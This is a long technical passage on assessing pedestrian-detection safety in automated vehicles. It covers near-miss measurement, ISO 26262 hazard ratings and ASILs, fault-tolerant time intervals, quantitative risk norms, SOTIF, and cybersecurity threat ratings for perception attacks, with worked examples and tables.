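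Researchers can also use two independent records to estimate how many near misses both sensors missed. Suppose a camera records 80 near misses, a LiDAR records 75, and 60 appear in both. The camera found 60 of the LiDAR's 75, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all near misses, there were 100 in total, five of which neither sensor recorded. The estimate is too low if a van hides pedestrians from both sensors.

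Reviewing the video by hand takes a lot of time. *AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents 96 hours of annotated video from New York and Bellevue, Washington, and software to search it. The software examined only 8.7% of the Bellevue video and 11.9% of the New York video in detail. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.84 and 0.80 against the annotations. Such software greatly reduces the work of review, but it starts from automatic detections and tracks, so it may skip the pedestrians the detector missed.

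To measure the miss rate, people would have to watch a random sample of the raw video, including periods without alerts. At ten near misses a day, 96 hours of video would contain about 40. If the system had missed six of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Reviewers also need footage copied before it reaches any point where an attacker could alter it, because they can't spot a missed pedestrian who has been removed from the video.

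On a test track, engineers can stage near misses with a dummy and a car that records its position by satellite, then count how many the system reports. They know the true TTC and PET of each run, but the track has no crowds or parked vans unless they add them. Liu found that accuracy fell sharply when a detector trained on one dataset was used on another, so a good result on a track may not carry over to a real intersection. Tests at the intersection itself, while it is closed to traffic, would be more informative.

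Near-miss counts are a poor way to detect a brief attack. Ten near misses a day add up to about 300 a month, and that total typically varies by about 17 in either direction by chance. An attack that hides one pedestrian for two seconds removes at most one near miss from the total. Detecting it would require comparing the two sensors' records encounter by encounter.

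## Rating the hazards under ISO 26262

Near-miss counts are useful only for judging a system that is already on the road, but carmakers have to decide much earlier how much care each part needs. For vehicle electronics they use ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, which covers harm from malfunctions. A separate standard covers harm from systems that are working as designed. The central step in ISO 26262 is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers list what a malfunction could do and rate each case.

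### From function to hazardous event

A HARA starts with the system under analysis, called the item, and a list of its functions. An emergency braking system, for example, detects vehicles and pedestrians, warns the driver and applies the brakes. For each function, analysts ask what would happen if it did not act, acted late, acted too weakly or too strongly, or acted for no reason.

*Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020), a study for the US Federal Transit Administration, applied this method to nine driver-assistance systems on a 40-foot city bus. For emergency braking alone, it lists 60 unsafe commands and 81 ways components could cause them. One recurring cause is perception software that misjudges the distance to a pedestrian.

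Analysts then describe the effect on the whole vehicle, regardless of its cause. A pedestrian missing from the detector's output becomes "loss of braking", and a phantom object becomes "excessive braking". A late result comes closest to "insufficient braking", because the car slows but not enough.

Loss of braking can kill someone crossing the road but is harmless on an empty road. In a HARA, engineers therefore rate each combination of a hazard and a driving situation, which the standard calls a hazardous event.

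### Severity, exposure and controllability

Each hazardous event gets three ratings. The exposure and controllability thresholds below come from the summary of the standard in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E): how often drivers meet the situation | Controllability (C): share of people involved who can usually avoid harm |
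|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | 90% or more |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Less than 90% |
| 4 | | Almost every drive | |

A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut based on adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum of 6 or less, or a zero for any class, gives QM ("quality management"), which means that the company's ordinary quality process is enough.

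According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the probability of harm depends on how often the source of the hazard appears, how long the vehicle spends in a situation where it matters, and whether someone can still control the outcome. The exposure and controllability ratings cover the last two factors. Neither they nor the severity rating covers the first, which here is how often the malfunction occurs, but the ASIL sets how rigorously developers must work on it.

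Developers of an ASIL C or D system have to do considerably more than those of an ASIL A system. For software errors, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reports that the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (continuing with reduced functions) at ASIL C and D, and independent software running in parallel at ASIL D. The standard places these demands on the development process because engineers have no accepted way to measure how often software will fail.

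The HARA ends with safety goals. Each one states what the system has to prevent or ensure and takes the highest ASIL of the hazardous events it covers. One of the 21 goals in the bus study is "Prevent loss of vehicle deceleration or braking", with ASIL C for emergency braking.

### Three hazards with and without a driver

The illustrative ratings below apply the standard's table to a car in town at about 50 km/h. The red-light hazard has two rows because the car can run the light itself or meet someone else who does.

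| Hazard | Car that assists a driver | Car without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian not reported, car does not brake | S3, E4, C1: ASIL B | S3, E4, C3: ASIL D |
| Red light reported late, car crosses the line | S3, E4, C2: ASIL C | S3, E4, C3: ASIL D |
| Another car runs the light and the report comes late | S3, E2, C2: ASIL A | S3, E2, C3: ASIL B |
| Braking for the car ahead starts late | S2, E4, C2: ASIL B | S2, E4, C3: ASIL C |

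An unbraked impact at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Almost every drive in town passes people on foot, so the exposure is E4. If at least 99% of drivers would see the pedestrian and brake, the controllability is C1 and the hazard is rated ASIL B. If nobody is driving, only the pedestrian can still avoid the collision, which makes the controllability C3 and raises the rating to ASIL D.

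Even an attentive driver may be unable to stop for the woman who steps out between two vans, which makes the event C3. But drivers meet this situation perhaps a few times a year (E2), so the rating is again ASIL B.

For the red light, C2 seems more realistic than C1 if the software normally stops the car, because the driver has to notice that the car is not slowing down. NHTSA's reports of Teslas that entered intersections on red describe drivers who did not intervene in time. A red-light runner on a collision course is rarer than a red light, so its exposure is lower. Late braking behind another car mostly leads to rear-end collisions, in which seat belts and the car body protect people. On a motorway the severity could be S3, which would raise the ratings to ASIL C and D.

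The bus study's ratings for emergency braking are similar, with ASIL C for loss of braking and ASIL B for insufficient braking. No hazard in the study reached ASIL D. The study covered only driver-assistance systems, and its ratings include credit for bus drivers' training, which offset the higher severity and exposure of driving a heavy vehicle among many pedestrians. Becker and colleagues warn that this credit may disappear in a bus without a trained operator, while the severity and exposure would remain.

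A vehicle with no driver does not always get a high hazard rating. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017), a rare example of a complete published HARA, covers an unmanned truck that follows roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways at no more than 12 km/h. If the truck fails to stop for a person standing on the hard shoulder, the rating is S2, E2, C1, which gives QM, because the person can step aside. This rating holds only at low speed, so keeping the truck below its maximum speed is a separate safety goal.

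### Lost warnings and unwanted braking

In the bus study, failure to warn the driver is rated QM for every system it applies to. It is the only hazard of the system that detects objects and warns but never brakes, so that whole system is QM. The driver is still responsible for looking out, as before the warning system existed. Harm occurs only if the driver also misses the pedestrian, which analysts can express as either good controllability or low exposure.

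Unwanted braking by the emergency braking system received ASIL C. The malfunction creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and the driver behind has to avoid the collision. Stolte and colleagues assume that this driver follows at 35 metres, reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². If the truck unexpectedly slows at 4 m/s² from 90 km/h, a following vehicle at the same speed can stop with more than 20 metres to spare, and they rate the event C2. If the truck brakes as hard as the vehicle behind can, the follower covers 37.5 metres before braking and hits it. They rate full braking C3, which leads to ASIL C, or to ASIL D if the wheels lock.

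*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a limit on unwanted braking from an example in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when a system works as designed. An emergency braking system may not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The limit is cautious because many unwanted braking events do not lead to a collision.

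Developers can often contain unwanted actions with a simple device. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. They give the example of lane keeping in an ordinary car. Extreme steering is uncontrollable and gets ASIL D, but a limiter on the steering force can meet that requirement without cameras. The remaining errors are mild enough for the driver to correct and are usually rated QM. Stolte and colleagues did the same for the truck, where a limit on the steering angle took over the ASIL D requirement and left the perception system with ASIL B.

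A limiter cannot help with a missed pedestrian, because the car must detect a pedestrian before it can brake for one. In a car without a driver, the high rating therefore applies to the cameras, the detector and everything else used to find people. Even with a driver, the ratings are hard to reconcile. By Werling and colleagues' reasoning, a missed pedestrian in an assisted car could be rated QM, whereas the bus study rates loss of braking ASIL C. The industry guideline that Becker and colleagues cite for light vehicles allows anything from QM to ASIL D for insufficient braking. The lower ratings are safe only if drivers who rely on the system stay attentive.

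### The fault-tolerant time interval

An ASIL does not say how quickly a car has to deal with a fault. The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) does. It is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the condition the car has to meet:

fault detection time + fault reaction time < FTTI

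Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its camera computer freezes just as the woman comes into view 25 metres ahead. With brakes that deliver 7 m/s², the car can still stop in time if braking takes hold within 0.81 s. This 0.81 s is the FTTI if engineers measure it up to the last moment at which braking prevents the collision. The example below assumes a backup detector that starts working only after a monitor detects the fault.

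| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Monitor notices three missing frames | 0.10 s |
| Car switches to the backup | 0.05 s |
| Backup captures images, finds the woman and confirms her | 0.25 s |
| Brakes build pressure | 0.15 s |
| Total | 0.55 s |

The car stops with 0.26 s to spare. If the woman appears 20 metres ahead, the interval shrinks to 0.45 s and the car hits her at 16 km/h. The backup would have to detect her in 0.15 s to meet the shorter limit with the same monitor, switch and brakes. Turkcan's roadside pipeline would need 0.21 to 0.26 s for the same steps, including the frames its tracker uses to estimate speed.

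Developers can save time by running the backup continuously and letting either detector trigger the brakes. This removes the monitoring and switching delays, so the total falls to 0.40 s and the car stops just short of the woman. The design needs a second computer and causes more unwanted braking, because a false detection by either system triggers the brakes.

Parallel detection also helps because a monitor that checks only timing cannot detect a missed pedestrian. The monitor's fault detection time is therefore unbounded, and only an independent detector can stay within the interval.

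If the car switches between two systems, the switch becomes safety-critical. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a design in which the logic that chooses between the normal and the fallback system has to meet ASIL D and finish every changeover within the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI).

The tolerable delay varies with the road and the traffic, as *COLA* (2023) also found, so a single interval has to suit the worst situation that the safety goal covers. Becker and colleagues note that intervals developed for cars may also need adjusting for buses, which take longer to stop.

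Computing times also vary from frame to frame. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that designing for the longest conceivable computing time is too pessimistic and designing for the average is unsafe. It proposes limiting how often the total delay may exceed a given value, setting that limit according to the safety goal, and having a fail-safe for when the delay does exceed it.

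### Experts rate the same hazard differently

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether experts agree on hazard ratings. They divided 12 people with functional-safety experience into three groups and asked them to rate two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one, the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes without cause. Each group rated both events in four rounds, and the researchers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds.

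In the first round, the ratings for hitting a pedestrian were A, B and C. In the second, two groups chose C, which requires strict safety measures, and the third chose QM, which requires only ordinary quality control. All three had agreed on a severity of S3. By the standard's table, exposure and controllability must have added up to 6 in the groups that chose C, and to 3 or less in the group that chose QM, unless that group rated one of them zero.

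The researchers then gave the groups rules for deriving severity and controllability from speed, distance and time to collision. In the next round, the groups again gave three different ratings for each event. In the last round, all three groups rated unwanted braking ASIL A, but they still disagreed about the pedestrian event. The rules did not cover exposure because the researchers expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure ratings for the pedestrian event varied more than those for severity or controllability.

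Khastgir and colleagues reply that the rules reduced the variation and that more complete rules would reduce it further. The evidence for this is weak because the groups discussed the same two events four times and might have converged without any rules. Rules can also make ratings consistent but wrong. For example, the controllability table rates a pod below 11 km/h as harder to control than one at 11 to 16 km/h.

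Another reply is that a safety goal takes the highest rating among its events, so one rating that is too low does little harm if the team has rated related events correctly. This protects against scattered errors but not against a team that tends to rate events too low. Khastgir and colleagues point out that carmakers have a reason to do so, since a higher ASIL makes development considerably more expensive.

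### More situations than anyone can list

The bus study describes situations by properties such as speed, weather, lighting and pedestrian traffic, each with a list of possible values. For emergency braking while driving forwards, these values can be combined in about 23,000 ways, and analysts would have to consider each combination for several hazards.

Defining situations more narrowly can also lower the rating. For a driverless car, missing a pedestrian in town is rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If analysts rate "pedestrian in dark clothes, at night, in rain, between parked vans" separately, drivers might meet that situation less than once a year. The exposure rating would then be E1 and the result ASIL A, although the pedestrian is in no less danger. ISO 26262 therefore requires analysts to keep situations broad enough not to lower the ASIL inappropriately.

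*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) raises a deeper problem. Analysts are supposed to look up exposure as a fact about the world, but a driverless car's own decisions affect which situations it meets. If it slows down near parked vans, it will rarely need to brake hard. A fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² would be dangerous for a human driver who expects full braking, but an automated car that has detected the fault can drive at 38 km/h instead of 50 km/h and stop in the same distance as before. Exposure also differs between places and seasons, and a HARA uses one value for all of them. Becker and colleagues found a similar problem for buses, since a railway crossing that most drivers seldom meet may lie on a bus's daily route.

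One response is to restrict where the vehicle drives. Stolte and colleagues first wanted their truck to pass obstacles by using the right-hand motorway lane, but decided this was too difficult and kept it on the hard shoulder and the entry and exit lanes. Even then, they needed several rounds to agree on a result, and they doubt that expert knowledge alone would be enough for a vehicle with more functions.

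Werling and colleagues reduce the list in another way, describing a situation only by what affects the consequences. Rain makes a missed pedestrian more likely, but it does not change the result of a complete failure to brake, so they leave it out until they estimate how often the system fails. Their system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but they say that even for such a system, no known method can be claimed to find every hazard.

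### Hazards behind a low rating

Engineers can mistake a QM rating for proof that a part is harmless. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, gives an example from hands-off motorway driving. The perception software checks whether the road is suitable before the driver may let go of the wheel. If it wrongly approves a road, the driver lets go on a road where the car needs the driver to steer.

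They rated this hazard QM in their HARA because the driver remains responsible, but they also rated it S2 (severe injuries) and C2 (up to one driver in ten unable to prevent them). In the ISO 26262 table, S2 and C2 give QM only if the exposure is E1 or E2. At E4 the hazard would be ASIL B, so the QM rating depends on the assumption that drivers rarely meet the situation.

The reply is that a QM rating only means ISO 26262 requires no special measures. The analysis under ISO 21448 can still identify the hazard and set a limit for it, as it did here. Werling and colleagues add that the remaining risk is testable when a driver can correct errors. Their example of an acceptable rate is one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, which a carmaker can check in road tests. This works only if the driver is watching the road. The operator of the Uber car in Tempe was responsible for braking but was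 looking at a phone.

### Limits on accidents instead of ratings

Warg and colleagues propose replacing the ratings with a quantitative risk norm, in which developers define classes of accident consequences, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and set a maximum frequency for each. The norm can also include classes for events that frighten people or cause damage without injuring anyone.

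They then divide all possible incidents into types by who is involved and how fast the impact is. Each type uses up part of one or more budgets. In an example from the paper, 70% of collisions with pedestrians or cyclists at less than 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. For every consequence class j, the contributions of all incident types k have to stay within the limit:

f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < limit(j)

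Each incident type becomes a safety goal, such as keeping collisions with vulnerable road users at less than 10 km/h below a stated frequency. The types are defined so that every conceivable incident belongs to one, which makes the list of goals complete. Nobody has to list situations in advance or estimate whether a driver could have intervened. Each limit covers all causes together, including component failures and people missed by a working detector.

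Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, give example limits for accidents with pedestrians and assume a car on a 50 km/h urban road meets a pedestrian on the road once every 1,000 hours. Dividing those 1,000 hours by the permitted time between accidents of each kind gives the share of encounters that may end in that kind of impact. The table combines these shares with the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h and a pedestrian 20 metres ahead.

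| Total delay before braking | Impact speed | Permitted frequency | Permitted share of encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.49 s | Under 10 km/h | One per 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 0.49–0.61 s | 10–20 km/h | One per million hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.61–0.81 s | 20–30 km/h | One per 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.81–1.08 s | 30–40 km/h | One per 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 1.08 s | Over 40 km/h | One per billion hours | 1 in a million |

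A developer can read these rows as a latency budget in which a delay of 0.55 s would be acceptable in one encounter in 1,000, and missing the pedestrian completely in one in a million. Real encounters often leave more room than 20 metres, so the table's delay limits are stricter than an average over all encounters would be.

The norm can also require a car to slow down. In an example from Krook and colleagues, a car drives at 60 km/h on a 70 km/h urban road, where it meets a pedestrian every 10,000 hours. It would hit 5% of these pedestrians at 10 to 20 km/h, or one every 200,000 hours, which is five times the permitted frequency. The car therefore has to drive more slowly on that road until it gets better at avoiding pedestrians.

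Such a norm openly permits a number of deaths, which critics may object to. Warg and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 also accepts some risk, only less visibly. They do see an ethical problem if a company meets its total budget with a car that mostly hits children. Preventing this requires separate limits for different groups of people.

Krook and colleagues leave open who should set the limits. One common choice is to require fewer injuries than human drivers cause, by some safety factor. Their top limit is much stricter, allowing one pedestrian impact above 40 km/h in a billion hours, whether or not the pedestrian dies. US drivers kill one pedestrian per 440 million miles, or about 15 million hours at an average of 30 mph.

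Such limits are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that at most one encounter in a million ends in an impact above 40 km/h, a company would need about three million encounters without such an impact. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, that is about three billion hours of driving.

Werling and colleagues get around this by using three different sensors and braking the car when at least two detect a pedestrian. In their example, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively in 1,000 encounters. If the sensors fail independently, the system fails to stop in time in about 1 in 90,000 encounters. Testing the whole car without measuring each sensor separately would take about 100 times as much data to support the same estimate. But if fog or glare made two sensors miss the same pedestrian in only 1 in 10,000 encounters, the failure rate would be at least nine times as high, and a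 test with 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal these shared failures.

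## Assessing model limits, attacks and roadside equipment

Fog can hide a pedestrian from a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, so that the car does not brake even though every component works as designed. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so carmakers use ISO 21448 for the limits of working systems and ISO/SAE 21434 for deliberate attacks. All three standards apply to vehicles, so it is unclear which one applies to a roadside camera.

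### A missed pedestrian without a fault

ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a system is safe if it does what its developers specified. It covers faults that make the system deviate from this specification, such as a broken cable or a programming error. A detector may give a poorly lit pedestrian a low score without any broken part or coding error, because the score results from what the network learnt from example images. ISO (2022) therefore has a separate standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, for systems that have no fault but do not perform well enough.

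The usual treatment of faults does not work for perception systems. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and measure their distance to within 1 metre. No current perception system manages this every time, so thorough testing will always find violations. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to correct every error they find. This is possible for programming errors, but improving a detector only reduces how often it misses people.

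Not everyone accepts separating sensor limits from functional safety, since a car that overlooks a pedestrian is clearly not doing what its developers intended. Werling and colleagues point out that engineers outside the car industry treat a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety, and that keeping two frameworks consistent takes extra work. ISO concedes that one could class such limits as systematic faults, or design faults, but says they need different remedies. The duplication is most burdensome in cars without an attentive driver, because the same cameras and computers then have to meet strict requirements for both faults and detection performance.

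### SOTIF: a dark coat on an unlit road

The central term in ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), is "functional insufficiency", which means a gap in the specification or a limit of what the technology can do. An insufficiency does no harm until a particular circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. An example is a woman in a dark coat crossing an unlit road in front of a car with its low beams on.

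| Term in the standard | In this example |
|---|---|
| Intended functionality | The car brakes for pedestrians by day and night |
| Performance insufficiency | The detector's score drops below the threshold when a person barely stands out from the background |
| Insufficiency of specification | The requirement gives a detection distance but no clothing or lighting |
| Triggering condition | Dark coat, no street lighting, low beams |
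| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake |

The Uber software in Tempe also had an insufficiency of specification, since its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Engineers rate the severity of the hazard and how well people can control it, as in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), but they do not derive an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). According to Abbaspour and colleagues, they have to examine the remaining risk whenever both ratings are above zero. Both are above zero here because an impact without braking can kill, and the driver may also fail to see a pedestrian in a dark coat.

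The developer then sets an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk that counts as reasonable. Common principles are that the system must be at least as safe as what it replaces, that it must prevent more harm than it causes, or that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose the developer allows one unbraked impact of this kind per 10 million hours of driving, and a car meets a dark-clothed pedestrian in its path on an unlit road once every 10,000 hours. The car may then miss at most one in 1,000 of these pedestrians.

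A validation target is the evidence needed to show that the car meets the criterion. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 such encounters without a miss. That would take 30 million hours of ordinary driving, so developers have to stage most of the encounters on test tracks or in simulation. By comparison, the Toyota Camry's five successful night runs with ordinary clothes in AAA's tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

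If the detector is not good enough, the developer can improve the system (for example, by adding an infrared camera), restrict its use (for example, by lowering the car's speed on unlit roads) or hand control to the driver. If the detector recognises a dark coat only 15 metres ahead and the total delay before braking is 0.45 s, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at 42 km/h or less.

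Developers can test detection of pedestrians in dark coats because they know about the problem. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest to deal with. *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from the standard in which a detector ignores a person on a skateboard because they move faster than the pedestrians in its training data. High-visibility clothing was probably another example until someone tested it, since few engineers would expect it to make a pedestrian harder to detect, as it seemed to do for the Honda in AAA's night tests.

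Developers can estimate what share of future pedestrian encounters will be of types missing from their test data. Suppose test drivers record 10,000 encounters, sort them into types and find 20 types that occurred exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, about 20 in 10,000 future encounters (0.2%) will be of a new type. Most of these will be harmless, but if the developer allows one miss in 1,000 encounters (0.1%), 0.2% is too large a share to ignore.

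### TARA: rating two attacks

Carmakers assess attacks through a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), following ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Analysts start with an asset, something whose compromise could hurt people, such as the video from a camera. They describe the harm to a road user (the damage scenario) and how someone could cause it (the threat scenario), and rate the impact from negligible to severe. They then work out the steps an attacker would have to take (the attack path) and rate its feasibility from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

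The standard does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, compare three methods that the standard offers as examples. The most detailed adds up points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The table applies this scale to two attacks, with illustrative ratings. In one, an intruder removes pedestrians from a roadside video feed, as in the Clemson study. In the other, someone uses a projector to slow a passing car's perception. The impact is severe in both cases because a pedestrian could die.

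| | Video feed, first attacker | Video feed, method public | Slowed car, first attacker | Slowed car, method public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Inside knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 | Difficult: 10 |
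| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total and feasibility | 21, low | 12, high | 44, very low | 18, medium |
| Risk value | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The intruder must reach an unattended cabinet or its network but does not need to know which detector is running there. The projector attack requires detailed knowledge of the car's detector and works only for the few seconds the car takes to pass. The rating for the video feed also assumes that a car or driver acts on a false all-clear. The impact is smaller if the attack only removes a warning.

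Publishing the method raises both risk values by two, although neither the camera nor the car has changed. Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in attacks on vehicle electronics, where one attack received all four feasibility ratings, depending on who carried it out and whether the method was public. They propose assuming that a component cannot resist an attack until there is evidence that it can. A software update can lower the rating again, because latency attacks tend to fail on detectors they were not designed for.

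The simpler methods can give misleading results for roadside equipment. One of them considers only how the attacker gets in, and rates access over a network as high and physical access as very low. Tampering with the same video would thus be highly feasible through the cabinet's internet connection and hardly feasible through its door. Another method uses a formula from a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities:

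E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V stands for the type of access, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether a user has to do something. For physical access V is 0.20, and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low feasibility, so a cabinet without a network connection would get the lowest rating even if its door had no lock.

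### Why attackers do not have a failure rate

Engineers can measure how often a cable breaks, but past frequencies are little help in predicting the next attack, because an attacker can choose when to act. For example, the three-sensor calculation by Werling and colleagues assumes that the sensors fail independently, so it does not apply if someone can deliberately disturb two of them.

ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, while ISO/SAE defines it in terms of feasibility and impact. Feasibility means how easy an attack is, not how often anyone will try it or whether anyone has a motive, so the lack of any publicly known crash from such an attack does not lower the rating. The rating also cannot be used in a numerical safety budget such as the one Warg and colleagues propose, because a low feasibility rating does not give a frequency to add to the others.

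Analysts can't yet estimate how often attacks on perception will happen, because there are no cases to count. If such attacks became common, analysts could estimate a rate, like those insurers use to price car theft, but it would be out of date as soon as someone published an easier method. Feasibility is a reasonable substitute for a rate when deciding which weaknesses to fix first, but it can't be used to estimate how many people a weakness will hurt.

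Protection against random faults doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. Some safety processors run every calculation twice and compare the results, but Breier and Hou cite research in which deliberately induced faults affected processors of this kind that were certified to ASIL D.

### One analysis or two

Safety and security analysts study the same harm, so it makes sense to combine their work. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that the impact ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 derive from the severity criteria of ISO 26262. Separate analyses can also leave gaps, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), ISO 26262 covers only the interface with cybersecurity.

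The same technical weakness can matter both in ordinary driving and under attack. *SoK* (2024), a survey of camera security, reports a test with a stop sign 10 metres from a camera and a laser aimed at the lens. The detector missed the sign, but found it with a score of 0.99 when the camera used high dynamic range, a mode for scenes with very bright and very dark areas. Carmakers already use this mode for glare and tunnel exits. In this test it also helped against an attack, but one sign in one setup does not show how general the benefit is.

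*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) examines the camera perception of a car that drives without constant supervision. For each of five known weaknesses of neural networks, it describes a hazard that can arise without an attacker and one or more threats from attackers. It rates the hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and the threats by impact and feasibility, then derives safety goals and countermeasures.

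| Weakness | Hazard without an attacker | Example of a threat | Risk from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | Someone places an unfamiliar object in the road | High |
| High computing demand | Perception is too late for the car to brake | Flickering lights slow perception | Medium |
| Lack of explainability | Developers cannot find hidden errors | Nobody can trace a manipulated classification | Medium |
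| Implausible output | The car swerves or brakes for something impossible | An object with an unrealistic shape misleads the car | Medium |
| Lack of robustness | Small changes to the image cause errors | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | High |

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that poor generalisation and lack of robustness are the most serious weaknesses. They also find that the ranking differs between safety and security, since implausible output is a relatively small problem for safety but a larger one for security.

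They rate the risk from an attacker who delays the perception output as low and recommend accepting it with monitoring. That rating looks too low, because their own hazard analysis describes late perception as a failure to brake that the driver cannot correct in time. If a pedestrian can die as a result, the impact is severe on ISO/SAE's scale, and the risk value is 3 even when feasibility is low.

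Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data or a panel of experts. Experts disagreed widely in the study by Khastgir and colleagues, so another team might rank the weaknesses differently. The Pavlitska study is better evidence that one team can do both analyses together than that its ratings are right.

A single combined score is harder to justify. An ASIL depends partly on how often drivers meet a situation, and a risk value depends on how easy an attack is, so the two have no common unit. One publication can also change an attack rating overnight, while a hazard rating can stay valid for years. Remedies can conflict too. Stopping a car whenever its perception seems unreliable protects it against many model limits, but lets an attacker strand it in traffic. Analysts can therefore use the same system description, list of harms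 and severity ratings for model limits and attacks, but they should keep frequency and feasibility separate and check each remedy against both kinds of risk.

### Standards for AI and for whole systems

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the road-vehicle standards to AI components, covering a trained model's safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring on the road. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) applies it to a pedestrian hidden behind parked vehicles, like the woman between the vans. A SOTIF analysis finds that the car cannot predict what hidden pedestrians will do and that its specification does not mention hidden areas. Under ISO/PAS 8800, this leads to a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. The equivalent requirement for the dark coat would be enough night-time images of people in dark clothing at the distances where the car has to react.

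According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers also have to link each safety requirement to the matching data requirement and reapprove any changed model before it goes back on the road. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the AI component. They argue that developers cannot take this for granted for cars without an attentive driver, because ISO 21448 suggests such a translation but is vague about how to do it. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision since October 2025.

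ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving at the level of the whole vehicle. It combines functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity in one safety argument. A carmaker can use it to argue that a car is safe with a detector developed under ISO/PAS 8800, which helps developers decide what the detector has to learn.

Another way to study the whole system is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from how the system is controlled rather than from broken parts. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which covers a medical robot, explains the method. Analysts draw the controllers, the processes they control and the feedback they receive. For each control action, they ask what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary, too early, too late or of the wrong duration.

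In a car, the planner controls the brakes and uses the detector's list of objects as feedback. The Uber car in Tempe braked too late because its developers had designed the software to hold back braking for a second. An analysis that looked only for broken components could have missed this. Analysts who ask why braking might come too late would include an overheating computer, a dark coat and a latency attack among the possible causes.

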